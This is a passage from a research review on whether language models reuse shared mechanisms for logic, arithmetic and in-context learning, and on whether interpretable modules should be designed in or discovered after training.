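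| Topic | Circuit survives in part | Letters only | Letters only |

### From letters to topics

To test the effect of topic, Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans", and others had false ones, such as "All people are blond". Ablating the circuit they had found using letters hurt performance on both kinds, so the model uses some of the same heads whatever the argument is about. Keeping only that circuit largely restored performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false.

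Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads, which encode knowledge of the world, contaminate the reasoning. This doesn't fully explain the result, because if those heads only interfered, fixing them at their average values should help the model reason from false premises. It didn't, which suggests that the model needs additional heads to reason from premises it has learned are false.

A second test gives more direct evidence of contamination. In the argument that all men are mortal because all humans are, replacing "men" should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". Such replacements made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words, the model's preference for the right answer fell by about three times its original size. This effect varied greatly between arguments.

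Some slightly newer models did better on letters than on words. Llama-3.2-1B completed every syllogism with letters correctly, compared with 81 percent of those with true premises and 70 percent of those with false ones. This is evidence against separate mechanisms for each topic, because a model that learned inference topic by topic should do worst with arbitrary letters. The evidence isn't conclusive, since logic textbooks make letters a familiar topic too. Pythia-410M also did better on letters but scored higher with false premises (51 percent) than with true ones (40 percent), so plausibility alone doesn't explain why words are harder.

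### Answers given at once

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, note that psychologists have long documented content effects in people, and that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found them in language models. They tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 combinations of premises, with equal numbers of true and false conclusions. The models judged whether each argument was valid, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

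| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, after reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

They measured the content effect as the average advantage when plausibility points to the right answer:

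content effect = ½ [(valid, true − valid, false) + (invalid, false − invalid, true)].

For immediate answers, this comes to 35 points in Qwen2.5-32B and 21 in Qwen3-14B.

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed directions in each model's activity by subtracting one average activity from another, as Li and Kim did for grammaticality. They based the validity direction on the model's verdicts on arguments, and the plausibility direction on its verdicts on whether single statements were true. In these two models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with at most 0.17 in absolute value between validity and two unrelated properties. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity could change its verdict on validity, and adding the validity direction could change its verdict on plausibility.

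A simple calculation shows how such an overlap could produce errors. Suppose the activity contains a validity signal of strength L along one direction and a plausibility signal of strength P along another, both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is c. A later layer that reads along the validity direction gets

L + cP.

If c is 0, plausibility has no effect on the reading. If c is 0.6, an invalid argument with L = −1 and a very plausible conclusion with P = 2 gives −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the model classifies it as valid. On this account, the model could use a single inference process that ignores content, with plausibility mixed into the result afterward. The steering worked only in late layers, where the model prepares its answer. This fits the account but does not show that an unbiased verdict exists in earlier layers.

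Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding a fixed vector, the difference between a model's average activity when judging validity and when judging plausibility. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but overall accuracy barely changed, at 82 percent. The model must therefore have become worse on arguments where logic and plausibility agree, so removing the bias did not reveal a reliable ability to reason. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 87 to 97 percent. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also reports that steering reduced content effects and improved accuracy.

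### How large the effect is in stronger models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models with 1 to 671 billion parameters on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy averaged 10.8 points higher when valid syllogisms had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions than when validity and believability conflicted. The gap was under 2 points in the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) but 47 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

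The largest gaps are misleading because the researchers count arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable. Their numbers imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and believability agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that rejected every argument, regardless of content, would therefore show a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 percent of valid arguments, and that low rate alone would produce about 43 points of its 47-point gap. The same flaw can explain why two models that accepted too many arguments had negative gaps.

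The small gaps in the best models are more reliable, since models that make almost no errors can't have a large bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict on an argument and its nonsense version 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. But several of the best models can reason at length before they answer, so these results may not show what they can infer without that reasoning.

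Small models from the same period still have the problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, and more success using the model to translate syllogisms into formulas for a separate logic program to check.

### Answers after written reasoning

Written reasoning reduced the content effect from 35 to about 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to less than 2 in Qwen3-14B. The reduction was significant across all the models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. However, the directions for validity and plausibility remained about as similar to each other as before, so writing out the steps seems to help the model reach the right verdict without separating the two concepts inside it.

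Two other results seem to conflict with this. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often has the same bias, with models producing steps that look logical but end in the plausible answer. Written reasoning may still reduce the bias without removing it, since even Qwen2.5-32B kept a bias of about 10 points. Poddar and colleagues found no significant benefit from asking models to think step by step, but their prompt also required a response of exactly one word, so it barely tested written reasoning.

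*DERELAB* (2026) tested for a related bias, whether models fail to revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. In Qwen3-32B, extended thinking suppressed this bias too.

### A shared mechanism that content can bias

The evidence favors a shared mechanism that is biased by content, rather than a fully content-blind one or a separate one for each topic. However, this evidence is much thinner than the evidence on grammar and arithmetic, where researchers have moved grammatical number between languages and sums between tasks. The closest equivalent for logic is the test by Kim and colleagues, which mainly concerns one form of syllogism in a small model from 2019. Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier circuit study of propositional logic.

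Broader studies add little evidence on this question. Han and colleagues include four logic tasks in their average for formal reasoning. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the components for evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and false" recurred across examples, but ablating them reduced performance only slightly more than ablating random components. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its circuits as specific to the models and datasets it studied.

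Some independent evidence suggests that transformers can represent the form of a sequence separately from its content. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines "symbol abstraction heads", which represent a word by its relation to the other words, so the first and last items in an ABA pattern get the same symbol whatever the word is. Researchers had already found such heads in large language models, and this study found similar ones in the first layer of the model it examined. The tasks involve continuing patterns, so it remains to be shown that models use these heads for deduction.

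Content effects can't show whether a model has one inference mechanism or several, because either could produce them. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. A model that learned to reason separately about animals and about medicine would have seen this pattern in both subjects, and would make similar mistakes in each. The absence of a content effect wouldn't prove that a model has one mechanism either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's near-perfect consistency could come from a single inference procedure or from several that all work.

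## How sharing arises in training and within a prompt

Watching a small network learn can sometimes show whether two skills share a mechanism, because a skill that relies on another should improve only after the network has learned the other.

### Learning the parts of a grammar together

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on invented languages defined by context-free grammars. Such a grammar builds strings by expanding symbols. For example, a sentence might expand into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Everything that one symbol can expand into, such as all possible noun phrases, forms a subgrammar.

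They proved that a model's error on the whole language is the sum of its errors on the subgrammars. If the model also handles each subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs, then

D = Σ pᵢDᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that subgrammar i occurs and Dᵢ measures how far the model's predictions for it are from the true probabilities. The condition amounts to reuse, at least in the model's behavior. A small transformer trained on nested parentheses met it only in part. Its error stayed low when the string grew longer at the same depth but rose as the nesting deepened, although the correct prediction was the same in both cases.

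During training, the error on all the subgrammars fell together, whereas children master simple structures first. This pattern may not extend to natural language, since Schulz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that GPT-2 learned in stages somewhat like a child's. Parallel learning doesn't show whether the subgrammars share weights. The researchers proved that it occurs if a training step that reduces the error on one subgrammar never increases the error on another. This condition could hold because the subgrammars use separate weights, or because they use the same weights in compatible ways.

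Schulz and colleagues also trained some networks on a single subgrammar before the full language. To compare networks that started from different random weights, they used centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. In the attention layers, 20 rounds of this pretraining raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.30 in two-layer networks, and 10 rounds raised it from 0.25 to 0.32 in four-layer networks. Scores in the MLP layers changed much less. The pretrained networks also distinguished more sharply between strings with and without the subgrammar. Early training on a subgrammar leads networks toward more similar solutions, but the researchers did no ablations to check whether the subgrammar had become a module.

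### Adding from the highest digit down

A person who adds 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 starts with the units, because each carry affects the next digit to the left. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on sums of four numbers below 1,000 and tracked its errors on each digit. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. It learned them in the same order when the researchers reversed the answers, writing 1740 as 0471, even though it could then have worked out each carry before needing it.

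Zhao and colleagues explain this by which patterns a network can detect early. Knowing only that one of the numbers ends in 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, since the other three numbers make every digit equally likely. But a number in the 900s makes a large total more likely. In general, a single input digit carries information only about the thousands digit of the total. Once the network can predict that digit, the range of possible totals is narrower, and within that range the hundreds digits of the inputs become informative about the next digit. The same then happens for the tens and the units. The network's error fell sharply each time its predictions began to match one of these correlations.

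When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random one, the network failed to learn the other digits. Most were still near chance after 400,000 steps. This is surprising because in the reversed format the network writes the thousands digit last, so it can't use that digit when writing the others. Learning to predict the thousands digit probably leaves something in the weights that the network also uses to predict the others, such as a representation of how large each number is. That would be reuse, but the researchers tracked errors and correlations here, not circuits.

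Skills that a network learns in parallel can also interfere with each other. In another task, a network had to identify the larger of two four-digit numbers or answer "equal" if they were the same. After about 200 steps it began to learn when to answer "equal", and for a while it got worse at comparing numbers that differed only in the thousands digit. Han and colleagues proposed that such interference is one reason modules form. The network eventually learned both skills, though the experiment doesn't show whether it did so by separating them.

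A network trained to sort numbers had a more lasting problem, sometimes joining the first digits of one number to the last digits of another. It did this in 6.6 percent of tests when two digit positions favored opposite orders, and in 3.6 percent when they agreed.

### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) examined the internals of a network that could have learned addition twice. In a typical problem, the network is given f = 17 and a = 42 and must compute f + 19. Other problems add two numbers or two variables. All sums are modulo 59.

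The network learned one adder for all three kinds of problem. Its first attention layer attaches each variable's name to its assigned number. The second fetches the two numbers to add, and the network's only MLP block adds them. Just before that block, the activity for a sum of two variables was nearly identical to that for the same sum in plain numbers. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adder and gave it every possible pair of numbers, it got 99.94 percent right. It represents numbers as points on circles, much as Llama-3.1-8B does.

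The network could also solve problems left out of training. The training data omitted about 30 percent of number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 whenever c was 1. Certain variables also never appeared in one of the two positions in the sum. The network got over 99 percent right on both kinds of new problem.

The adder formed first, within about 5,000 steps, and by then the network was almost perfect on plain numbers. Accuracy on variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when attention began to fetch the numbers assigned to them. Exoo and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of the network to show why an existing adder helps. If attention shifts slightly toward the right number, the adder gives the right answer a higher probability, so gradient descent strengthens the shift. The network can therefore learn which number to attend to from training on the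 answers alone.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that this kind of routing is hard for networks to learn. It was easier here because a number enters as the same vector wherever it appears, and attention can deliver it to the adder in a consistent form. The researchers had also removed the first layer's MLP block, so addition could happen only in the remaining block, although different neurons there could still have handled different kinds of problem. Even so, the network learned to route one variable thousands of steps after the adder was ready. Until about step 14,500, it failed when that variable appeared in a position where it had never appeared in training.

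### Solving new tasks from examples

In these problems the prompt supplies new numbers, but the operation is always addition. In-context learning, the third sense of learning "from scratch", also requires the model to infer the operation from the prompt.

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by mod p.

Each prompt contains examples of x, y and z for one choice of a and b, but not the values of a and b. With p = 29, there are 29² = 841 possible tasks. Six-layer networks trained on at least 256 of them could also solve tasks outside their training data.

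A smaller case shows how this is possible. Let p = 7 and let the hidden values be a = 2 and b = 3. The prompt gives two examples:

- x = 1, y = 2, so z = 2 + 6 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.
- x = 3, y = 1, so z = 6 + 3 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7.

Suppose the question is x = 2, y = 4. Both numbers are twice those in the example with x = 1, so z must also double, to 2. He et al. call this method ratio matching. It works only if the question is a multiple of a single example.

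The question x = 5, y = 5 is twice (1, 2) plus (3, 1), though it is not a multiple of either example alone, so the answer is 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. The hidden rule gives the same result, since 10 + 15 = 25, which is 4 modulo 7. He et al. call this method modular regression. Here, the two examples are enough to answer every question, and the network never has to work out a and b.

Four-layer networks behaved as if they used ratio matching when given one or two examples and modular regression when given about ten. Two-layer networks mostly stayed with ratio matching because they were good at multiplying an example but poor at adding examples together. Both methods use the same few operations for every task. For instance, one attention head in the first layer of the two-layer network arranged numbers in the same pattern of circles whatever the values of a and b.

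### Recognizing a task or working it out

A network that has memorized a list of tasks could instead answer the same questions by picking out the task that fits the examples. Seven pairs of values for a and b fit the example with x = 1, but only a = 2 and b = 3 fits both. A network that has stored this pair can apply it, while one that hasn't will fail. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calls picking out a stored task "task retrieval" and working out a new one "task learning". He and colleagues think their networks relied on retrieval when they had few training tasks.

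In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the two approaches use different circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of ten symbols. A Markov chain generated each string, using a table that gave the probability of each possible next symbol based on the current one.

Networks trained on few chains learned to recognize which chain had produced a string. The second attention layer averages information about neighboring symbols into a summary, and the last MLP block uses this summary to recall the chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took the summary from one chain's string and inserted it while the network was reading another's, the network made the predictions that fit the first chain. The network uses the same mechanism to recognize every chain, but it has to store a separate table of probabilities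 for each.

Networks trained on many chains instead formed an induction head, which here averages over what followed the current symbol earlier in the string. This one procedure works for any chain, including ones the network has never seen.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In these two experiments, the rule changes from prompt to prompt but each number or symbol keeps the same identity. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) varied the identities too. They trained a four-layer transformer on facts about groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to a few laws, as hours do on a clock. The facts use 16 letters whose meanings change with every sequence, so "ab = c" might be true in one sequence and false in the next.

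With enough facts in the prompt, the network was almost always right, even about combinations that appeared nowhere else in the sequence. It also succeeded on eight-element groups that were absent from its training data. It used several general strategies, including copying the answer from an earlier statement of the same fact, or from "ba" when the question was "ab", and finding the identity element, which leaves everything it combines with unchanged.

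Another strategy, cancellation, works by elimination. Suppose a, b and c form a group and the prompt contains aa = b and ac = a. Combining a with different letters must give different results, so ab cannot be b or a and must be c.

One attention head does most of the copying. Over 97 percent of the time, it favors the answer it attends to, even if that answer is wrong. When a question includes the identity element, the same head instead lowers that element's probability as an answer. Several strategies therefore reuse this head, but it is not specialized for any of them.

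The network did much worse on questions that required chaining facts together, answering about 60 percent correctly. It learned this skill last, after copying, identity and cancellation. Identity and cancellation improved together, and Todd and colleagues suggest this is because both involve ruling out answers.

The network in *Assign and Add* also learned a group operation, addition modulo 59, but its numbers have fixed meanings, and it learned to represent them on circles. The network whose letters change meaning learned rules about how symbols relate. A language model encounters both ordinary numbers and algebra with arbitrary letters, so instead of learning the skill once, it might learn two mechanisms for what is mathematically one operation.

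### A familiar skill with a new step

All of these networks were trained on little besides the kind of task they were tested on. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave general language models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked for 3 + 3, where the expected answer was 7. The models had probably seen few such prompts in training. With 16 examples, Google's open model Gemma 2 9B gave the expected answer in 86 percent of tests.

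On off-by-one sums, six attention heads in the model's later layers add most of the extra 1. When Ye and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The model therefore still computes the normal sum and then adjusts it.

Each head supplies part of the adjustment. For example, one raises the probability of the next number, while another lowers the probability of the original number. When the researchers added the output of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only asks the model to repeat a number, its prediction rose by one. The same six heads helped the model shift the letters of multiple-choice answers and encode letters in a simple cipher, though other parts of the model contributed to those tasks too.

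Gemma 2 combined its ordinary adder with a general ability to detect and apply a shift. It neither built addition from the examples nor simply selected a complete procedure it already had. This answers the question about the third sense of "from scratch" for at least one case.

The ability has clear limits. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, because a column carries at 8 instead of 10. The model seemed to add in base 10 and then sometimes correct the result. It was right in 93 percent of tests where both bases give the same answer, but in only 14 to 16 percent of those where they differ. It had learned the correction but not when to apply it. Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because many base-8 sums have the same answer in base 10.

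A model can also share more features between languages as it reads further into a text. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) repeated the comparison of translated paragraphs sentence by sentence. The last sentences of the English and French versions usually had more features in common than the first. For unrelated sentences the overlap tended to fall, so the increase probably occurs because the model represents the shared meaning more fully as it reads.

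### Practicing the parts first

Prompts often introduce simple things before combining them, as textbooks do. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects what a network learns. Their combined task is to compute b raised to the power aˣ, modulo 59. They trained some networks on prompts with examples of aˣ, then bˣ, then the combined task. They trained others on the same kinds of example, but never put the parts and the combination in one prompt.

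Both kinds of network learned to solve the task for new pairs of a and b. But only those that had practiced the parts in the prompt could often answer a combined question correctly before seeing any combined examples.

The networks can't compute b raised to the power aˣ by feeding the practice answer for aˣ into the next step. For example, with modulo 7 instead of 59, and a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, the practice answer for aˣ is 9 modulo 7, or 2. Using that as the exponent gives 5², which is 4 modulo 7, but the right answer is 5⁹, which is 6 modulo 7. Powers of 5 modulo 7 repeat every 6 steps, so the network needs 9 modulo 6, or 3, as the exponent. It must therefore infer a from the practice examples and compute this different intermediate value. Probes found the value in the networks that had practiced the parts, mainly in earlier layers, but much less clearly in the other networks.

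Lee and colleagues then gave the networks practice examples for one pair of a and b, followed by a combined task that used a different pair. Networks trained with ten examples of each part and four of the combination had come to depend on the parts, so they failed and did not improve as they saw more combined examples.

Networks trained with four examples of each part and 16 of the combination did improve somewhat. During training, they learned to infer the combined task directly, and then learned the parts. Later, they seemed to use the parts mainly for the first combined question. The same network can therefore contain both a composed solution and a separate one for the whole task. The evidence from probes is only correlational, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but the mismatched prompts show that the practice examples affect the answers.

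### Conditions that favor one shared solution

Variety in the training tasks is the best-supported explanation for how sharing arises. Gibson and colleagues found that networks formed the general circuit only when trained on more than about 94 chains. Exoo and colleagues found that their network had to be trained on at least a quarter of all number pairs to add the rest correctly.

The speed of learning affects whether a network shares a circuit across tasks, and a lack of space to store each task separately may also contribute. With somewhat more than 94 chains, networks formed the general circuit first and later switched to recalling stored chains, so they must have had room to store them. Gibson and colleagues propose that the first circuit to become useful takes over the predictions, leaving little training signal for the other. When they slowed the learning of the general circuit, the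 number of chains needed for it to form roughly doubled. When they made memorizing easier by giving the network the current chain's identity, the number rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights formed different circuits.

The mix and order of the data also affect the result. To handle all sums of two variables, the network in *Assign and Add* needed data with about one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers. The networks trained by He and colleagues learned nothing from randomly mixed batches, so each batch had to include every training task equally. Lee and colleagues found that long runs of combined examples made a separate solution more likely, while short runs favored reuse of the parts.

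Both small and large networks can fail to solve new tasks. When He and colleagues trained networks on 256 tasks, those with two layers never learned to solve new ones. Four-layer networks learned to, and still had some of the ability at the end of training. Six-layer networks also learned to but later lost the ability, apparently because they had enough capacity to memorize the training tasks instead of using a general method. With more varied data, from 512 tasks, the six-layer networks no longer lost it.

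Zhao and colleagues also found that a network about ten times as large, and a language model with a billion weights already trained on general text, learned the digits of a sum in the same order, from the thousands digit down. Training the smaller network to write out its intermediate steps did not reverse the order.

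## Whether to build modules in or find those that form

Developers choose a network's data, size and architecture, which affect how much machinery it shares between tasks. People who want to inspect, correct or remove a skill can design the network so that the skill forms in a known place, or they can train it in the usual way and search for the skill afterward. The better choice depends on how the network stores the skill.

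If a network has learned several tangled copies of a skill, a search that finds only one misses others that still work. This is a reason to build in separation, as gradient routing, expert models and sparse training try to do. If separate modules form unaided, building them in is unnecessary, and researchers need to find them instead. If a skill lies along directions that span many neurons, the tools for finding and editing it must work on those directions rather than on individual neurons.

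If a network learns a skill separately in each context, that is a reason to build in a module for the skill, but only if the network does not learn another copy outside that module. A module that forms on its own is useful only if researchers can tell that they have found all of it. Feucht and colleagues could not establish this even for the shared adder in Llama-3.1-8B, because the model could still do some sums without the neurons they identified.

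A researcher who wants to learn how a model reached one answer needs to trace only the copy of the skill it used, but removing the skill requires finding every copy, including any that no test has activated.

### An argument from the human brain

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) argues that models will need to be modular to use language as people do. One network of brain areas responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still solve arithmetic problems and play chess. The brain thus separates formal competence (knowing the rules of a language) from functional competence (using language to reason and act).

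Language models seemed to have acquired only the first. GPT-2 already wrote grammatical sentences, and a model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86 percent on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, compared with 89 percent for people. Models were worse at reasoning. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did badly on three-digit sums, and GPT-4 still had trouble with long numbers. Writing out the steps helped but did not make the answers reliable.

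Mahowald and colleagues conclude that predicting the next word produces formal competence but is probably not enough for functional competence. They propose two remedies. In architectural modularity, developers join separate systems, such as a language model and a calculator, planner or memory. In emergent modularity, developers train a single network under conditions that encourage specialized parts to form. Mahowald and colleagues don't say which is more promising, though they suggest that explicit separation may be the safest way to get humanlike language use.

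Their premises about weak reasoning no longer hold. Llama 3 8B, with about one-twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, can do three-digit sums without writing any steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes on syllogisms, even those made up of nonsense words. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

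The premise about training has held up better, since developers now follow next-word prediction with extensive training aimed at reasoning. But Llama 3 has no built-in reasoning module, so competent arithmetic evidently doesn't require one. The case for building modules into models to make them more capable is therefore much weaker than it was.

The emergent version remains as a prediction that models good at both language and reasoning will use separate mechanisms for them. The evidence partly supports this. Han and colleagues found a sharp boundary between language and reasoning, but Hanna and colleagues found that the formal tasks they studied shared few mechanisms even with one another. The prediction could still fail, because a system without this division could in principle behave the same way, as Mahowald and colleagues accept.

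Most of this dispute is irrelevant to people who want skills separated so that they can inspect or remove them, because their reason holds even if models are good at arithmetic.

### What engineers gain from modules

Salatiello makes a broader case, drawing on engineering and biology as well as AI. Engineers can do six things with a modular system: split a problem into parts, substitute a better module, add one, exclude one, reorganize the design around existing modules, and port a module to another system. People would need to exclude a module to remove a dangerous skill, and to substitute one to correct a faulty skill.

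Salatiello writes a modular model as

f(x) = g(r(x)),

where x is the input, r is a routing function that selects which modules to run, and g combines their outputs. Routing can be hard, so that each module is either on or off, or soft, so that every module runs and contributes in some proportion. Hard routing saves computation, but ordinary gradient descent can't train it from end to end, and developers have to use methods such as reinforcement learning. Soft routing is easier to train. It also lets every module influence every answer, which makes it harder to remove one without side effects.

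Two of Salatiello's arguments for modular design are less convincing. One relies on the No Free Lunch Theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. Salatiello infers that developers should build modules for particular problems instead of a single general system. But language, arithmetic and logic are a tiny group of related problems among all possible ones. They share steps such as finding the relevant item in a text and copying it, so one architecture may suit them all.

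The other concerns efficiency. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times the 3.15 megawatt-hours that a human brain uses in 18 years. Modularity may explain some of that difference, but brains and language models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell how much from this comparison.

Salatiello also acknowledges that good modular architectures are hard to design and suggests using the brain as a guide to which functions the modules should have.

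### Moving knowledge out of the network

Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, proposes a more drastic separation, in which machines would keep much of their knowledge in an external store that they can read and write. This store could complement or replace today's opaque models. It would consist of graphs whose nodes are embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words, images and other things. Drexler calls these graphs quasilinguistic neural representations. An embedding can express finer distinctions than a word, and a graph can express more kinds of relationship than a sentence. Bayesian Investor's *QNR prospects* (2022), a review of Drexler's full report, describes the idea as a way to combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

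Suppose the store links a node for John Lennon to one for Yoko Ono as his spouse. The transformers that Wang and colleagues trained had to hold two copies of a fact like this to use it at two different depths. A store needs only one copy, because the network can look it up at any step. Correcting that copy also corrects the fact for every system that uses the store.

Drexler describes the safety benefits in a longer essay, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. Because the store is built from separate units with distinct relationships, people should be able to identify and edit entries much as they edit statements. In the worst case Drexler considers plausible, people could tell that an entry is about stars and not molecules, but not what it says about them.

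The proposal suits facts better than skills. Drexler gives the 824th digit of pi as an example of knowledge that doesn't belong in a network's weights. He expects networks to keep common sense and the skills they use constantly, which would presumably include grammar and much everyday inference. The store could also hold rules and programs, but the network would still have to determine when to apply them.

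A reader of the essay raised a more basic objection, calling it "conservation of computation". If a network restricted to simple, readable graphs can still do everything an unrestricted network can, the complicated processing has probably moved into the parts without that restriction. Drexler replied that designers can influence where knowledge goes by giving each system only slightly more capacity than its own tasks require and letting it retrieve other knowledge from the shared store.

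An experiment by Csordás and colleagues gives some reason to think this could work, since their small networks shared more of their weights once they had no unused ones. But that experiment did not involve an external store, and Drexler's prospectus reports no experiments. Limiting the network so tightly would also make it somewhat less capable, which is hard for a developer to accept when facing competition.

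### The case against designed divisions

The history of grammar learning in neural networks is a reason for caution about building modules in. Mahowald and colleagues recount that many researchers expected grammatical competence to require strong built-in assumptions about language, and some thought statistical learning could never achieve it. Transformers then learned grammar by predicting words, without explicit rules. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this pattern "the bitter lesson" in 2019. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use more computation had overtaken methods built on human knowledge.

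This history is about performance, but some users would accept a weaker system if they could check it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, and this can rule out an opaque model, however accurate.

Designers also have to decide where one module ends and another begins, and a network may divide the work differently on its own. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about dates by adding ordinary numbers and converting the result, whereas a designer might build a calendar module that counts around a circle of 12 months. Llama 3 8B uses mostly different top neurons for addition and subtraction, which a designer might put in one arithmetic module.

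Brain research also leaves unclear where one module should end and another begin. Han and colleagues treated physical and formal reasoning as separate domains, as they are in their account of the brain. But Mahowald and colleagues list physical reasoning, logic, mathematics and code among the tasks of a single brain network. They also find that some ways of inferring what a speaker means belong with formal competence and others with functional competence.

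Researchers who would rather study the parts that form say these may already be readable. Cammarata describes an early image model, InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret, even though the model size and amount of training data stayed the same. Nobody had specified what any neuron should do, so developers may be able to make networks easier to read without choosing the modules themselves.

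Readable parts can still combine in ways that are hard to predict. The Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who doubts some of Cammarata's conclusions, worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. His example is deliberately absurd, but the same problem occurs in ordinary arithmetic. Each rule in the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described is simple, but whether the model subtracts correctly depends on the combined effect of all the rules.

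This objection applies to designed modules too. A developer may understand a language module and a planning module completely and still not foresee what they will do together.

### What a calculator makes checkable

A calculator is about as good as a designed module can be. Its function is exact, engineers can verify it, and anyone can repeat its calculations. Suppose a language model with a calculator receives the question "What month is twenty months after October?"

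| Step | Where it happens | What a log of calculator calls reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that the question calls for a calculation | Network | Only whether the model made a call |
| Turn October into 10 and choose addition | Network | The numbers and operation, but not the reason for them |
| Compute 10 + 20 = 30 | Calculator | Everything |
| Turn 30 into June | Network | Nothing, unless the model makes another call |

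In Salatiello's formula, the calculator is one of the modules, while the routing function r and the combining function g remain inside the network. A reader can use the log to verify that 10 + 20 is 30, but not that these were the right numbers to add. If the model had misread October as the ninth month, the user would have received a wrong answer even though the calculator added correctly.

The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that these other steps matter. Many of the model's wrong answers about months came after it had computed the correct sum internally, so a calculator that only added would not have helped with those. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded, and a model that doesn't recognize that a question requires addition may not call the calculator at all.

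Mahowald and colleagues describe an approach in which the model translates the whole question into a program and a separate system runs it. For this question, the program could be "(10 + 20) mod 12", which gives 6, or June. This makes the conversion visible too, and a person can compare the program with the question far more easily than they could inspect thousands of neurons. The translation still happens inside the network and can go wrong in the same ways as before.

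Removing the model's ability to add is harder, because the network has its own adder and can still use it after developers take the calculator away. The network can also add without calling the calculator, so a log of calls doesn't record all the arithmetic the model does. Developers who build a module for a skill the network can learn anyway may end up with two copies, which they wanted to avoid. If they want a complete log, they also have to stop the network from learning or using its own version.

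### Giving up on a complete account

Some researchers hoped for years to find nearly all the modules that form in a network, rather than build them in. Anthropic's interpretability team, which traced the addition and citation circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models are doing at other levels of detail.

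Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly, with experiments to measure progress.

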